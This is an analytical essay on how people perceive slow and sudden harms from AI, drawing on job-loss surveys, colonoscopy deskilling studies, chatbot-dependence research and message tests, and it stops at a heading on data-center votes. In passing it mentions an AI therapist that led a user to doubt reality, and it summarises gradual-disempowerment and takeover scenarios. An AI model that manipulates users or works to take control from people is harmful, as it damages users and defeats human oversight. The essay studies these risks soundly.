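For some workers, AI decides whether they are hired or which tasks they get. In February 2023 a research team recruited more than 1,500 American workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. After a first survey, the team offered each worker one of two eight-minute tasks. One paid $3 and came with a flattering description, while the other paid $1. Some workers learned that an algorithm had chosen their task, and others that a member of the human resources team had.

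The team also varied what workers read during the task. Some classified expert comments about the benefits of AI, some classified comments about its dangers, and the rest classified comments about the fashion industry. Several days later, the workers answered another survey, seemingly from a different employer, about whether governments should use algorithms instead of people to make various decisions.

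Having an algorithm for a boss made no detectable difference to these views, even for workers who got the worse task. It did affect how well they worked, how long they worked and how willing they were to work, so they had noticed it. Reading comments moved their views toward those in the comments, even when the comments contradicted what they had thought before, and the change was still there days later.

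This result may not contradict Weber's claim that experience outweighs description, because the comparison was uneven. The comments dealt with AI's effects on society, which was close to the topic of the final survey, while the experience was a single decision about $2. A worker who gets the less attractive task also learns little about whether the algorithm was fair. As some political scientists have argued, people often keep a personal experience separate from their views on policy unless the news or a politician connects the two.

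The experiment is evidence that reading about AI can change minds for longer than the few minutes of a survey, though it did not measure fear of losing work either. In the card-deck experiments, by contrast, safe experience weakened the effect of a warning. The workers in the AI experiment probably had little experience with AI in early 2023, and a warning may be more persuasive to people who have not yet used a tool for months without harm.

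### Whether employment data contradict the fear

Hartley and colleagues report that workers' fears "are not borne out" by what has happened to jobs. They compared occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, using the model

y(o, t) = α(o) + δ(t) + β × D(o) × Post(t) + error

Here y is an outcome such as the number of job advertisements for occupation o in month t, α(o) is the occupation's usual level, and δ(t) is the change common to all occupations that month. D(o) is the occupation's exposure to AI, and Post(t) is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 after it. If AI was destroying jobs, advertisements should have fallen more in exposed occupations than in others, which would make β negative.

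To make the results easier to interpret, the study converted each occupation's exposure into a predicted share of workers using AI. An occupation with a predicted share ten percentage points higher had 2.7 percent fewer job advertisements after ChatGPT's release, relative to other occupations, with a standard error of 2.7. Its workers' monthly chance of moving from a job into unemployment was 0.14 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 0.12. Neither result differs significantly from zero.

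The confidence interval allows for an increase in the monthly chance of unemployment of up to about 0.37 percentage points, from a starting level of about 1.1 percent, so the results don't prove that nothing happened. If everybody faced the same risk, that increase would add six or seven percentage points to a worker's chance of becoming unemployed over two years. This is well below the 20 percent that workers gave, but it would be a good reason to worry. The method also can't detect a loss that affects all occupations equally, because δ(t) would absorb it.

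Hartley and colleagues did find a large effect when they measured exposure with a score from the AI company Anthropic. Job advertisements fell by 11 percent for every ten points of predicted use. They give this result less weight because Anthropic built the score largely from records of how people use AI, and struggling companies may use it more. Their objection is reasonable, but their statement that the findings hold with an alternative measure of exposure is true only for layoffs. They also cite several studies that found losses among young and entry-level workers, which an average across all workers could hide.

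The timing of the data matters most. The data on job advertisements end in February 2025 and the data on layoffs in November 2025, but workers were asked in March 2026 to predict what would happen by March 2028. These data can show that AI had not yet caused mass layoffs, but not that the workers' prediction was wrong. Hartley and colleagues accept this in their conclusion, leaving open whether workers are foreseeing real losses or misreading their own experience.

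Many workers had become afraid of losing work to AI, although few of them had suffered this harm and it was barely detectable in statistics. Weber's account of gradual hazards predicts calm in these conditions. It could still explain the half of the workforce who put their risk near zero, but the fear of the other half must come from somewhere else, such as using AI, hearing about layoffs elsewhere, or being able to picture the loss. People also know what unemployment is like from earlier recessions, so the harm is familiar even if the cause is new.

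The last possibility fits Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota interviewed for the Associated Press article *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). His biggest concern about AI was losing jobs, including his own. He said he could "just see a train of self-driving trucks" running up and down the interstate around the clock. He was imagining this scene, but it was vivid and took place on a road he knew.

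### From concern to a signature

People could express a lot of concern about losing their jobs and still not act on it. In late 2024, Battiston and colleagues measured both concern and action in a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They asked whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and offered a choice of three petitions: one to promote the technology, one to protect workers from it, and one to do both. At the end, people who had chosen a petition could follow a link to sign it on Change.org.

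| Measure | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expected AI to reduce jobs | Control group (3,304 people) | 66% |
| Wanted politicians to intervene | Control group | 64% |
| Said they would sign a petition | Control group | 45% |
| Said they would sign a petition | Everyone | about 43% |
| Signed one on the website | Everyone | about 3% |

For every 14 people who said they would sign, about one did, even though signing took a few minutes at most and cost no money. One would expect this if many people are concerned about AI without feeling much urgency.

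But the drop may have little to do with AI. People who finish a survey are often in a hurry, and some don't want their name on a public website. The survey included no petition on another subject, so we can't tell whether people are less willing to sign one about AI than one about, for example, hospital waiting times. And 3 percent could still mean many signatures. Battiston and colleagues calculate that the same rate across the whole population would produce 6.8 million in the United States alone. A petition that size would be hard to ignore, but the estimate is optimistic because most people would never be shown the link.

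Signing a petition also did not always show fear. Of those who signed, 52 percent chose the balanced petition, 36 percent the purely pessimistic one about protecting workers and 12 percent the one in favor of AI. Only about 1 percent of the whole sample therefore signed the pessimistic petition. Wanting politicians to intervene does not always show fear either, because a person may want them to support the technology. Respondents also knew little about AI, and only 24 percent correctly answered that language models work by prediction, rather than by following fixed rules or copying the human brain.

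Battiston and colleagues cite research by Borwein and colleagues, who found that automation and AI did not increase support for candidates promising to protect workers in the way that offshoring did. Both can put people out of work, so concern about jobs alone doesn't explain the difference. Voters may get angry about offshoring more easily because they can see a closed factory and blame a foreign competitor.

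Battiston and colleagues also tested whether politicians could turn concern about AI into support for intervention. Before answering, some participants read a statement by a fictional politician that was optimistic about AI, pessimistic or balanced. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Descriptions of AI's effects can therefore change opinions about policy, even though Menon and Zhang's forecasts did not. One reason may be that the politician promised particular kinds of policy, while the forecasts only predicted job losses. However, all three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for some specific measures, namely redistribution and constraints on big technology companies.

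Willingness to sign a petition fell by about 3 points among people who read the optimistic or balanced statement, even though the balanced statement had made its readers more likely to want intervention. Seeing a politician present both sides may have persuaded people that something should be done and also that somebody was already dealing with it. That reassurance would resemble the relief that Weber thought follows a single precaution, but Battiston and colleagues did not measure worry. Uncertainty may also explain the drop, since the balanced statement emphasized that nobody knows what AI will do to jobs.

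Private decisions might reveal urgency better than petitions. Hartley and colleagues cite research showing that workers who expect a layoff change their spending before they lose any income. If the workers who give AI a one-in-three chance of taking their jobs have started to save more or look for other work, they feel some urgency, even if they never sign a petition. If they have changed nothing, their answers may be guesses with little feeling behind them.

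### Concern and rank in late 2026

By late 2026, polls clearly showed that Americans were concerned about AI. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults at the end of September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

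In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had put the share at 63 percent. The two figures are almost identical, but 16 percent of Pew's respondents were unsure, whereas nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. The similarity therefore doesn't show that opinion stayed the same during those seven months.

Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27 percent of workers told Gallup they worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Far more Americans, seven in ten, told Quinnipiac that AI would cut jobs, so many people evidently expect AI to take someone else's job. The Gallup question covers all technology, but such a large increase in one year suggests that personal worry may not stay low.

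AI was not voters' top issue before the midterm elections in November. In a Pew survey, the economy came first for supporters of both parties (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). Voters' top priorities in Gallup's poll were the economy, healthcare and the war in Iran (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). In an AP-NORC survey, the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*).

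Global warming was in a similar position in 2006, and competition for attention could explain both. Political parties may also contribute. Battiston and colleagues found that AI was not prominent in party platforms or politicians' social media posts in Europe or the United States, so voters had few reminders of it. That had begun to change by the 2026 campaign, when data centers became an issue in several major races. Even so, 39 percent of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI well, so concerned voters have little reason to choose a candidate based on AI.

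A low rank may also understate the fear. Pollsters usually list "the economy" and "AI" as separate issues, and a truck driver who expects to lose his job to a self-driving truck could reasonably choose the economy. Someone whose electricity bill has gone up because of a data center could likewise choose the cost of living. To find out how much concern about AI is behind these answers, pollsters would have to ask people who choose the economy what they fear will happen to it.

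## Doctors who lose skill, chatbot users who drift, and harms without an event

A doctor who comes to depend on AI and gets slightly worse at working without it may never find out, because the doctor is unaware of what they now miss. People who lose a job to AI know that it has happened, so Weber's argument should fit doctors' loss of skill better than it fits unemployment. The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube.

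### The Polish colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and remove them. A doctor's detection rate is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and patients are better protected against bowel cancer when that rate is high. Some doctors now use AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared how well doctors at four Polish centers worked without this software before and after it arrived. The centers had installed it in late 2021 for a randomized trial, which turned it on for some dates and off for others. The study used records from roughly three months on either side of the change, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each center while doctors got used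 to the software. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Period | Procedures | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the software, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centers, and adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the estimate.

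Every doctor in the study got the software, so there was no comparison group, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. Doctors tired or hurried by the extra work might find fewer growths. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its bowel screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the records don't show.

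The last row of the table is a reason to take this objection seriously. A pooled analysis of 20 trials, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, found that AI raises the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. If the doctors had kept their old skill and gained that much from the software, they should have found adenomas in about 36 percent of procedures when it was on. They found them in 25 percent, no more than before the software was introduced. A change in the workload or the mix of patients, for example, may have lowered detection on all days.

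Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI. The doctors in those trials also switched between working with and without AI, so it may have looked good partly because using it had made their unassisted work worse. If so, AI would have added little to what the Polish doctors could already do, and no change in workload or patients would be needed to explain the table. The study can't show which explanation is right.

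The fall was also very uneven. The detection rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five female doctors, but only from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 men, a change small enough to be chance. The two centers with the highest starting rates fell the most. This could be regression to the mean, since a group that starts unusually high partly through luck will tend to fall back. Regression could explain why some groups fell further than others, but it explains the drop in the overall average less well, because good and bad luck should mostly cancel out there.

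It is unclear how much the missed adenomas mattered. Doctors found about six advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per 100 procedures in both periods, and they found six cancers before the change and eight after it, so the missed adenomas may have been mostly minor. But advanced adenomas are uncommon, and the confidence interval is wide enough to include an increase or decrease of almost half.

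Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of practice could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the study, suggested something similar. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practice that part less and turn their attention to other parts, which is harmful only if they still need to do that part themselves. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials.

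### Later studies in Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 percent in the first phase and 27.2 percent in the last. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, but most of that increase disappeared when the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few procedures in the last phase. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same, which is roughly what chance would produce.

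This study is larger than the Polish one and found no loss of skill, but it contradicts the Polish result less directly than it seems to. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary and fade once the software is gone. If so, it is more like a habit of waiting for the software's signal than a lost ability. The two studies also measured different things, and a count of larger polyps would not show a decline if the Polish doctors were mainly missing tiny adenomas. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian confidence interval includes a fall of about five points.

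In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a single Japanese hospital that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve with practice over such a long period, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI.

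A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests a different problem, in which the software draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. This harm would occur while the software is on, and a rising detection rate would conceal it. Doctors working without AI had found more of the larger adenomas, and had found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate.

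The evidence on training is also thin. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better, but the study evaluated only six people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. Nobody has yet reproduced the fall from 28 to 22 percent, so it is probably best treated as a plausible early warning.

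### Why a doctor could not feel the change

Suppose the whole fall was real and AI caused it. A doctor who did 20 unassisted colonoscopies a month would previously have found adenomas in an average of 5.7 patients, and would now find them in 4.5. That is 1.2 fewer a month. If every patient has the same chance p of a detected adenoma, and one result doesn't affect the next, the monthly count has a standard deviation of

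√(20 × p × (1 − p))

The standard deviation of the monthly count is 2.0 at the old rate and 1.9 at the new one, so chance moves the count more than the loss of skill does. If the doctor compared a random month from before the loss with one from after, the later month would look at least as good about 40 percent of the time.

To separate the change from luck, the doctor would need a certain number of procedures in each period:

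n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change. With rates of 28.4 and 22.4 percent, n is about 820.

| Length of each period | Procedures in each | Fewer detections expected | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
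| 1 month | 20 | 1.2 | about 7% |
| 1 year | 240 | 14 | about 33% |
| 41 months | 820 | 49 | about 80% |

A doctor working alone would therefore need almost seven years of records to detect the change reliably. The calculation assumes that the rate drops all at once and then stays constant, and that the patients remain similar throughout. Neither is likely over seven years. The Polish researchers could detect the change in six months because they pooled data from 19 doctors, who averaged only 42 procedures each before the change and 34 after it.

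Most people don't keep count, and a doctor who relies on impressions has even more trouble noticing a loss of skill, because a missed adenoma looks exactly like a healthy bowel. In the card-deck experiments, people at least saw the bad card when they drew it. Here the bad outcome may be a cancer that appears years later, perhaps at another hospital, and nobody could say with confidence that a particular examination should have prevented it. A moving baseline could make the loss even harder to see.

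Doctors can easily compare days with and without the software, but that comparison is misleading. They found adenomas in 25 percent of procedures on days with it and 22 percent on days without it. The difference could be chance, but a doctor who noticed it would conclude that AI was helping, and only the records from the previous autumn suggest otherwise.

There is a little evidence that the doctors were unaware of losing skill. Budzyń and Romańczyk worked at one of the four centers, and The Hospitalist quotes them as saying they had expected a small effect at most and were surprised by how large and consistent the drop was. They were looking for a loss of skill and found one by analyzing the data.

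### Trajectory neglect and chatbot users

Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating harms that depend on a history of AI use, because people who discuss or test AI safety concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They trace it to low visibility, unclear attribution and difficult measurement. The Polish study illustrates the first two. A missed adenoma leaves nothing to see, and even with complete records the researchers could not separate the effect of the software from that of the workload. Doctors at least agree on the detection rate as a measure, but there is no equivalent for someone who talks to a chatbot every evening.

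The part of the proposal about testing is easier to defend than the part about attention. Companies often check a chatbot by looking for unacceptable replies. As Li and colleagues argue, finding none does not show that months of use are safe, just as checking individual posts would not show that a social media feed is harmless. What a chatbot says can shape what a person asks next, and a chatbot with memory can carry a mistaken assumption about the person from one conversation into another.

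The part about attention is harder to test because nobody knows how large most long-term effects of chatbots are. Li and colleagues use social media to suggest what to look for, but they don't assume that repeated use is harmful, since a person who changes over months of conversation may have become more confident or less lonely.

Small effects also don't have to build up. Suppose each conversation pushes someone's habits by an amount s, and a fraction r of the accumulated push survives until the next conversation. After n conversations, the total is

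s × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If half of the accumulated push survives from one conversation to the next, the total never exceeds 2s, however many conversations the person has. If 90 percent survives, the total levels off at 10s. It grows without limit only if all of the push survives, reaching 200s after 200 conversations. A test of a single reply can measure s at best, so researchers have to follow people over time to estimate r, the fraction that survives.

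For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, published in 2025, Cathy Fang and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type or speak to it, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

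People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end. A cumulative harm would produce this pattern, but the researchers did not randomize how long people used the chatbot, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The randomized comparisons found smaller and more mixed effects. People assigned to personal conversations ended slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. Voice seemed better than text at first, though the advantage shrank among heavy users.

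Everyone in the experiment used a chatbot, so the results can't show whether using one is worse than not using one. Four weeks is short for a harm that might take years. Li and colleagues cite research in which, over the course of a week, people felt less lonely just after using AI companions. Both findings could be true, since a habit can bring relief each evening and still leave a person more isolated after a year. A better test would randomly assign some people to stop or cut down and follow everyone for much longer.

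### How slow harms might end in catastrophe

Some researchers think slow harms from AI could add up to something far worse than missed adenomas or loneliness. Kasirzadeh illustrates this idea, the accumulative hypothesis, with an imagined future in which manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, distrust, economic upheaval and rights violations make one another worse, until society collapses under a shock it would once have survived. For example, a population that no longer trusts its news or government would find it harder to organize a response to a large cyberattack.

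There is evidence for several of the harms, such as AI-made disinformation and fraud, but the claim that they will combine into an irreversible collapse is an argument supported by a scenario. It depends on the harms reinforcing each other faster than people repair them. Societies sometimes repair slow damage, as many did with polluted air and leaded gasoline, and the hypothesis doesn't show that AI would be different. It is mainly useful for identifying a route to catastrophe that someone watching only for a sudden AI takeover would miss.

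Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), but in their version no final shock is necessary. It goes roughly like this:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI may become a cheaper or better substitute in most of these roles.
3. Competition pushes companies and governments to make the substitution, even if most people would prefer that nobody did.
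4. As institutions come to need people less, votes and consumer choices lose their force, and people who have lost influence in one area find it harder to defend it in the others.

Therefore people could permanently lose control of their institutions without any AI system seizing power.

The first step has some historical support. Governments that live on oil revenue, for example, depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less accountable to them. The competitive pressure in the third step is also familiar. The second step is a forecast, and the employment figures that Hartley and colleagues analyzed show little sign of it so far. The claim of permanence may be the weakest part. If the change is gradual, voters will still have power for years and could use it to share out the profits of AI or to reserve some decisions for people. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that each change looks reasonable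 at the time, and that by the time the whole pattern is obvious, voters may have too little power left to reverse it. That answer relies on people failing to notice slow change, which Weber's argument is supposed to explain.

### Whether slow harms worry people less

If people neglect slow harms, they should rate them as less worrying than sudden ones. Clearer Thinking, an organization that publishes tools and research on reasoning, collected some relevant data in October 2025. Travis M., in *Study Report*, describes how 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 possible problems with AI, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). From most to least worrying, the order was:

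| Rank | Concern | Rank | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation | 9 | Plagiarism of human work |
| 2 | Scams and manipulation | 10 | Bias and discrimination |
| 3 | Authoritarian control | 11 | Inequality |
| 4 | Loss of jobs | 12 | People using AI secretly |
| 5 | Concentration of power | 13 | Superintelligence |
| 6 | Autonomous weapons | 14 | Low-quality AI content |
| 7 | Handing more control to AI | 15 | Relationships with AI |
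| 8 | Ideological bias | 16 | Suffering of AI systems |

Slow harms do not consistently rank last. Scams and autonomous weapons, which have obvious victims, rank fairly high, while low-quality content and relationships with AI rank near the bottom. But concentration of power, which is also slow, ranks fifth. The most useful comparison is between two ways of losing control to AI, where people were more concerned about the slow one. Handing AI more and more decisions ranks seventh, and a superintelligence that gains the power to shape civilization ranks thirteenth.

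Respondents may have thought the slow version was more likely, since the survey called superintelligence "hypothetical". Small differences in rank also mean little, because the scores of neighboring items overlap. Only the top three stood clearly above most of the rest. Every item except the suffering of AI systems scored above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), including relationships with AI, which the survey defined partly in terms of unhealthy dependence.

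Half of the participants also read a longer description of each problem, with examples such as criminals who clone a child's voice to get money from a parent. Epstein's theory suggests that such stories should arouse more feeling than a bare definition. Participants who read them were only 0.14 points more concerned on the five-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance. Many people may already have known the stories or had settled opinions.

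Travis M. made the survey's list by searching the internet for worries that people had already expressed, so it would miss any harm that nobody had noticed. It has no item about losing skills. Like the headline experiments, the ratings also can't show how often people think of slow harms.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did ask experts about a harm of this kind, overreliance on AI. The 272 AI experts assessed 24 risks using the Delphi method, in which people give ratings anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. Overreliance ranked eighth for overall concern but only twentieth for severity.

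Experts ranked overreliance higher for concern than for severity, so they seem to have been more concerned about it than their own damage estimates would suggest. If they worried mainly about vivid disasters, the ranks should have been reversed. However, the severity ratings covered only the years to 2030, and the scale defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A harm that takes twenty years to develop would have done only part of its damage by 2030. Both ranks could be reasonable if experts had later decades in mind when they rated their concern.

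Two slow processes, power centralization and competition between AI developers, were also among the five highest risks on the severity list. Both can develop without a single event to mark their arrival. The rankings came from experts, though, and Weber would expect people who work with evidence to be more alarmed than the public by a danger known mainly through analysis.

Doctors are a better test, because they might lose a skill without feeling it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a survey of American health-care workers in which 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Few of them are likely to have measured a decline in their own work. They had probably read about the danger, thought it through, or noticed that they were using AI for things they used to do themselves. By Weber's argument, a harm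 like this should cause little worry, but most of these doctors said it worried them.

We can't tell from their answers whether they feel any urgency. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals record performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular periods of work without it. Both measures take time and effort, so the number of doctors who ask for them would indicate urgency better than the number who say they are worried.

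## A simulated future, message tests and data-center votes as ways a risk comes to feel close

A slow hazard might worry people more if they could picture it in their own lives. Weber suggested simulating global warming's effects on people's homes or on places they visit and value. The aim is to increase psychological closeness, which is how near a risk feels in time, place, likelihood and social connection.

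Weber based the proposal on work by Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, who suggested that people think of distant events abstractly and near ones concretely. A hurricane due tomorrow brings to mind particular streets and windows, while coastal flooding in 50 years brings to mind very little. Abstract ideas arouse weak feelings, so the immediate sacrifices needed to cut emissions seem worse than the distant harm they would prevent.

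Weber also warned of two side effects, the finite pool of worry and the single-action bias, but the evidence for both is thin. More fundamentally, it is unclear whether making a risk feel closer changes what people want done about it.

### Writing a story about one's own future

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, tested this with software that helps people write about their own lives under a future risk. It works in four steps:

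1. The participant answers questions about their circumstances and daily life.
2. Three AI agents prepare the story. One writes how the event begins for that person, another predicts its effects on them, and a third combines the two into a plot.
3. The participant reads the opening and continues the story for six or seven minutes.
4. Whenever the participant pauses, a fourth agent suggests a few more words, which the participant can accept or ignore.

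The researchers told the fourth agent not to describe the writer's thoughts or emotions, because early testers had objected when it did. Participants accepted about one suggestion in six. They wrote most of the emotional content in the stories themselves, with the AI adding physical detail.

The first experiment, in April 2026, had 1,007 American participants and was about science funding. One group wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut grants for training specialists. A second group read an expert-written short story about a girl whose cancer was cured by immunotherapy. A third used the same software as the first to write about meeting a celebrity or about sounds turning into colors.

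The second experiment, in August, had 894 participants and was about a cyberattack on satellites. Its vignette came from a NATO workshop and described how such an attack would disrupt everyday life. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much higher the personalized-story group scored than the other two groups.

| Experiment | Outcome | Compared with the vignette | Compared with unrelated writing |
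|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Closeness | +0.36 | +0.80 |
| Science funding | Policy attitudes | +0.16 | +0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security | Closeness | +0.38 | +0.90 |
| Satellite security | Policy attitudes | +0.54 | +0.67 |

In the satellite experiment, people rated from 1 to 9 how well they could see effects on their daily lives. The average was 7.9 after writing the personalized story, 7.0 after reading the vignette and 6.0 after unrelated writing.

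Some of this gain was almost guaranteed, because participants in the first experiment rated how clearly they could imagine funding cuts affecting them just after spending six minutes imagining it. The comparison vignette also described a successful treatment rather than a cut. The NATO story was a fairer comparison because it described the same kind of danger as the personalized story, which still made the danger feel closer.

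### Why closeness need not change attitudes

The two stories made the risk feel closer by nearly the same amount, but the satellite story changed attitudes much more. Someone can vividly imagine waiting for a doctor and still think the money should go elsewhere, or that funding cuts wouldn't cause the delay.

Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people already had settled opinions about science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security, and political ideology explained more of the variation in people's views on it (3.9 percent, against 0.7 percent for satellite security). The personalized story raised support by 0.32 standard deviations over the vignette among participants who knew little about science funding, but made no difference among the rest. If this explanation is right, making a risk feel close might change opinions more easily on an unfamiliar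 AI harm, such as a gradual loss of skill, than on job losses.

The experiments also measured attitudes differently. In the first, participants said how much American science had benefited them over the past decade, and a story about a future delay gives people little reason to change that answer. In the second, they said how important satellite security was to them personally, which nearly repeats the question about how close the issue felt. But that overlap can't explain the whole result, because participants also became more willing to vote against politicians who would cut funding for satellite security.

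Participants' comments suggest two other obstacles. Some became so absorbed in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about the policy. Others didn't believe the story, and one called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable." A concrete detail such as a 14-month wait helps people picture a danger, but it also gives them something specific to disbelieve.

To estimate how much of the change in attitudes came from closeness, the researchers used mediation analysis. In its simplest form, this fits two equations:

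closeness = constant + a × story + error

attitude = constant + b × closeness + d × story + error

Here "story" is 1 for people who wrote the personalized story and 0 for the comparison group. The product a × b is the indirect effect, which supposedly works through closeness, and d is the rest of the story's effect. Their sum is the total effect.

| Comparison | Total effect on attitudes | Through closeness (a × b) | Everything else (d) |
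|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding, against the vignette | 0.16 | 0.17 | −0.01 |
| Science funding, against unrelated writing | 0.10 | 0.33 | −0.23 |
| Satellite security, against the vignette | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Satellite security, against unrelated writing | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.12 |

The second row is odd, and a simple explanation is that b is too high. Taken literally, the row would mean that the story increased support for science funding by bringing the issue closer, but reduced it in some other way that nearly canceled the gain.

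The estimate of a is trustworthy because the researchers randomly assigned who wrote which story. They did not assign how close each person felt, so b is only a correlation. A person with a chronic illness might find science funding relevant and also support it, without one causing the other. Among people who had written about celebrities or colors, those who felt closer to science funding also supported it more, though nothing in the experiment had made them feel closer to it. If the true value of b were about 0.12 instead of 0.41, closeness would account for the whole gain of 0.10 and there would be no negative effect to explain.

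The researchers calculated that a hidden factor would have to be fairly strong to eliminate the indirect effects, producing a correlation between the unexplained parts of closeness and attitudes of about 0.4 in the first experiment and 0.6 in the second. They acknowledge that their analysis is consistent with closeness changing attitudes but can't establish that it does.

Learning may also have played a part. In the satellite experiment, about a third of the useful comments on what had worked described discovering a hidden dependence on satellites, often for card payments. Someone who learns this has a new reason to protect satellites and can act on it without feeling afraid.

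Neither experiment was about harm from AI, and neither measured worry or followed people after the session. Both stories centered on an obvious event. To write one about a doctor's gradual loss of skill, the software would have to invent an event, such as a missed cancer. Bringing a danger closer only in time may do less, since changing the year in forecasts of job loss had little effect on worry.

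### Which AI dangers people say would move them

People who campaign about AI have to choose which dangers to emphasize. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and chose the one most likely and the one least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative.

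Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health came next, and messages about extinction did worst. The researchers conclude that people respond to what feels concrete and immediate.

Messages about job losses did best and those about inequality did badly, though both harms can build up slowly, so the ranking does not separate slow harms from sudden ones. Closeness explains the order somewhat better, but mental health scored low even though it is also close to many people's lives. That low score came mostly from one message, about an AI therapist who made a user doubt what was real. Without it, people chose the mental health messages as most persuasive about as often as least persuasive. Each theme had only three messages, so one awkward sentence can change the result.

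This method gives only relative scores. One message would come first even if none moved anybody. A message about extinction could come last on average but still strongly affect a minority, which may be all a protest movement needs. Participants also only reported what would make them act, and the petitions in Battiston and colleagues' survey showed how rarely people follow through.

Even the winning theme may not lead to political action. In focus groups, people who feared for their jobs often thought retraining was their own responsibility, whereas Golin and Rauh's participants looked to the state or a union.

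The researchers come from the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want to build public pressure for AI regulation. They hope that rules such as safety tests before release and independent audits, adopted because of familiar harms, would also protect against catastrophe. The test supports a strategy they already favored, which is a reason for some caution. But they also consider extinction a serious danger, so its last place in the test was not a convenient result for them.

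### Votes against data centers

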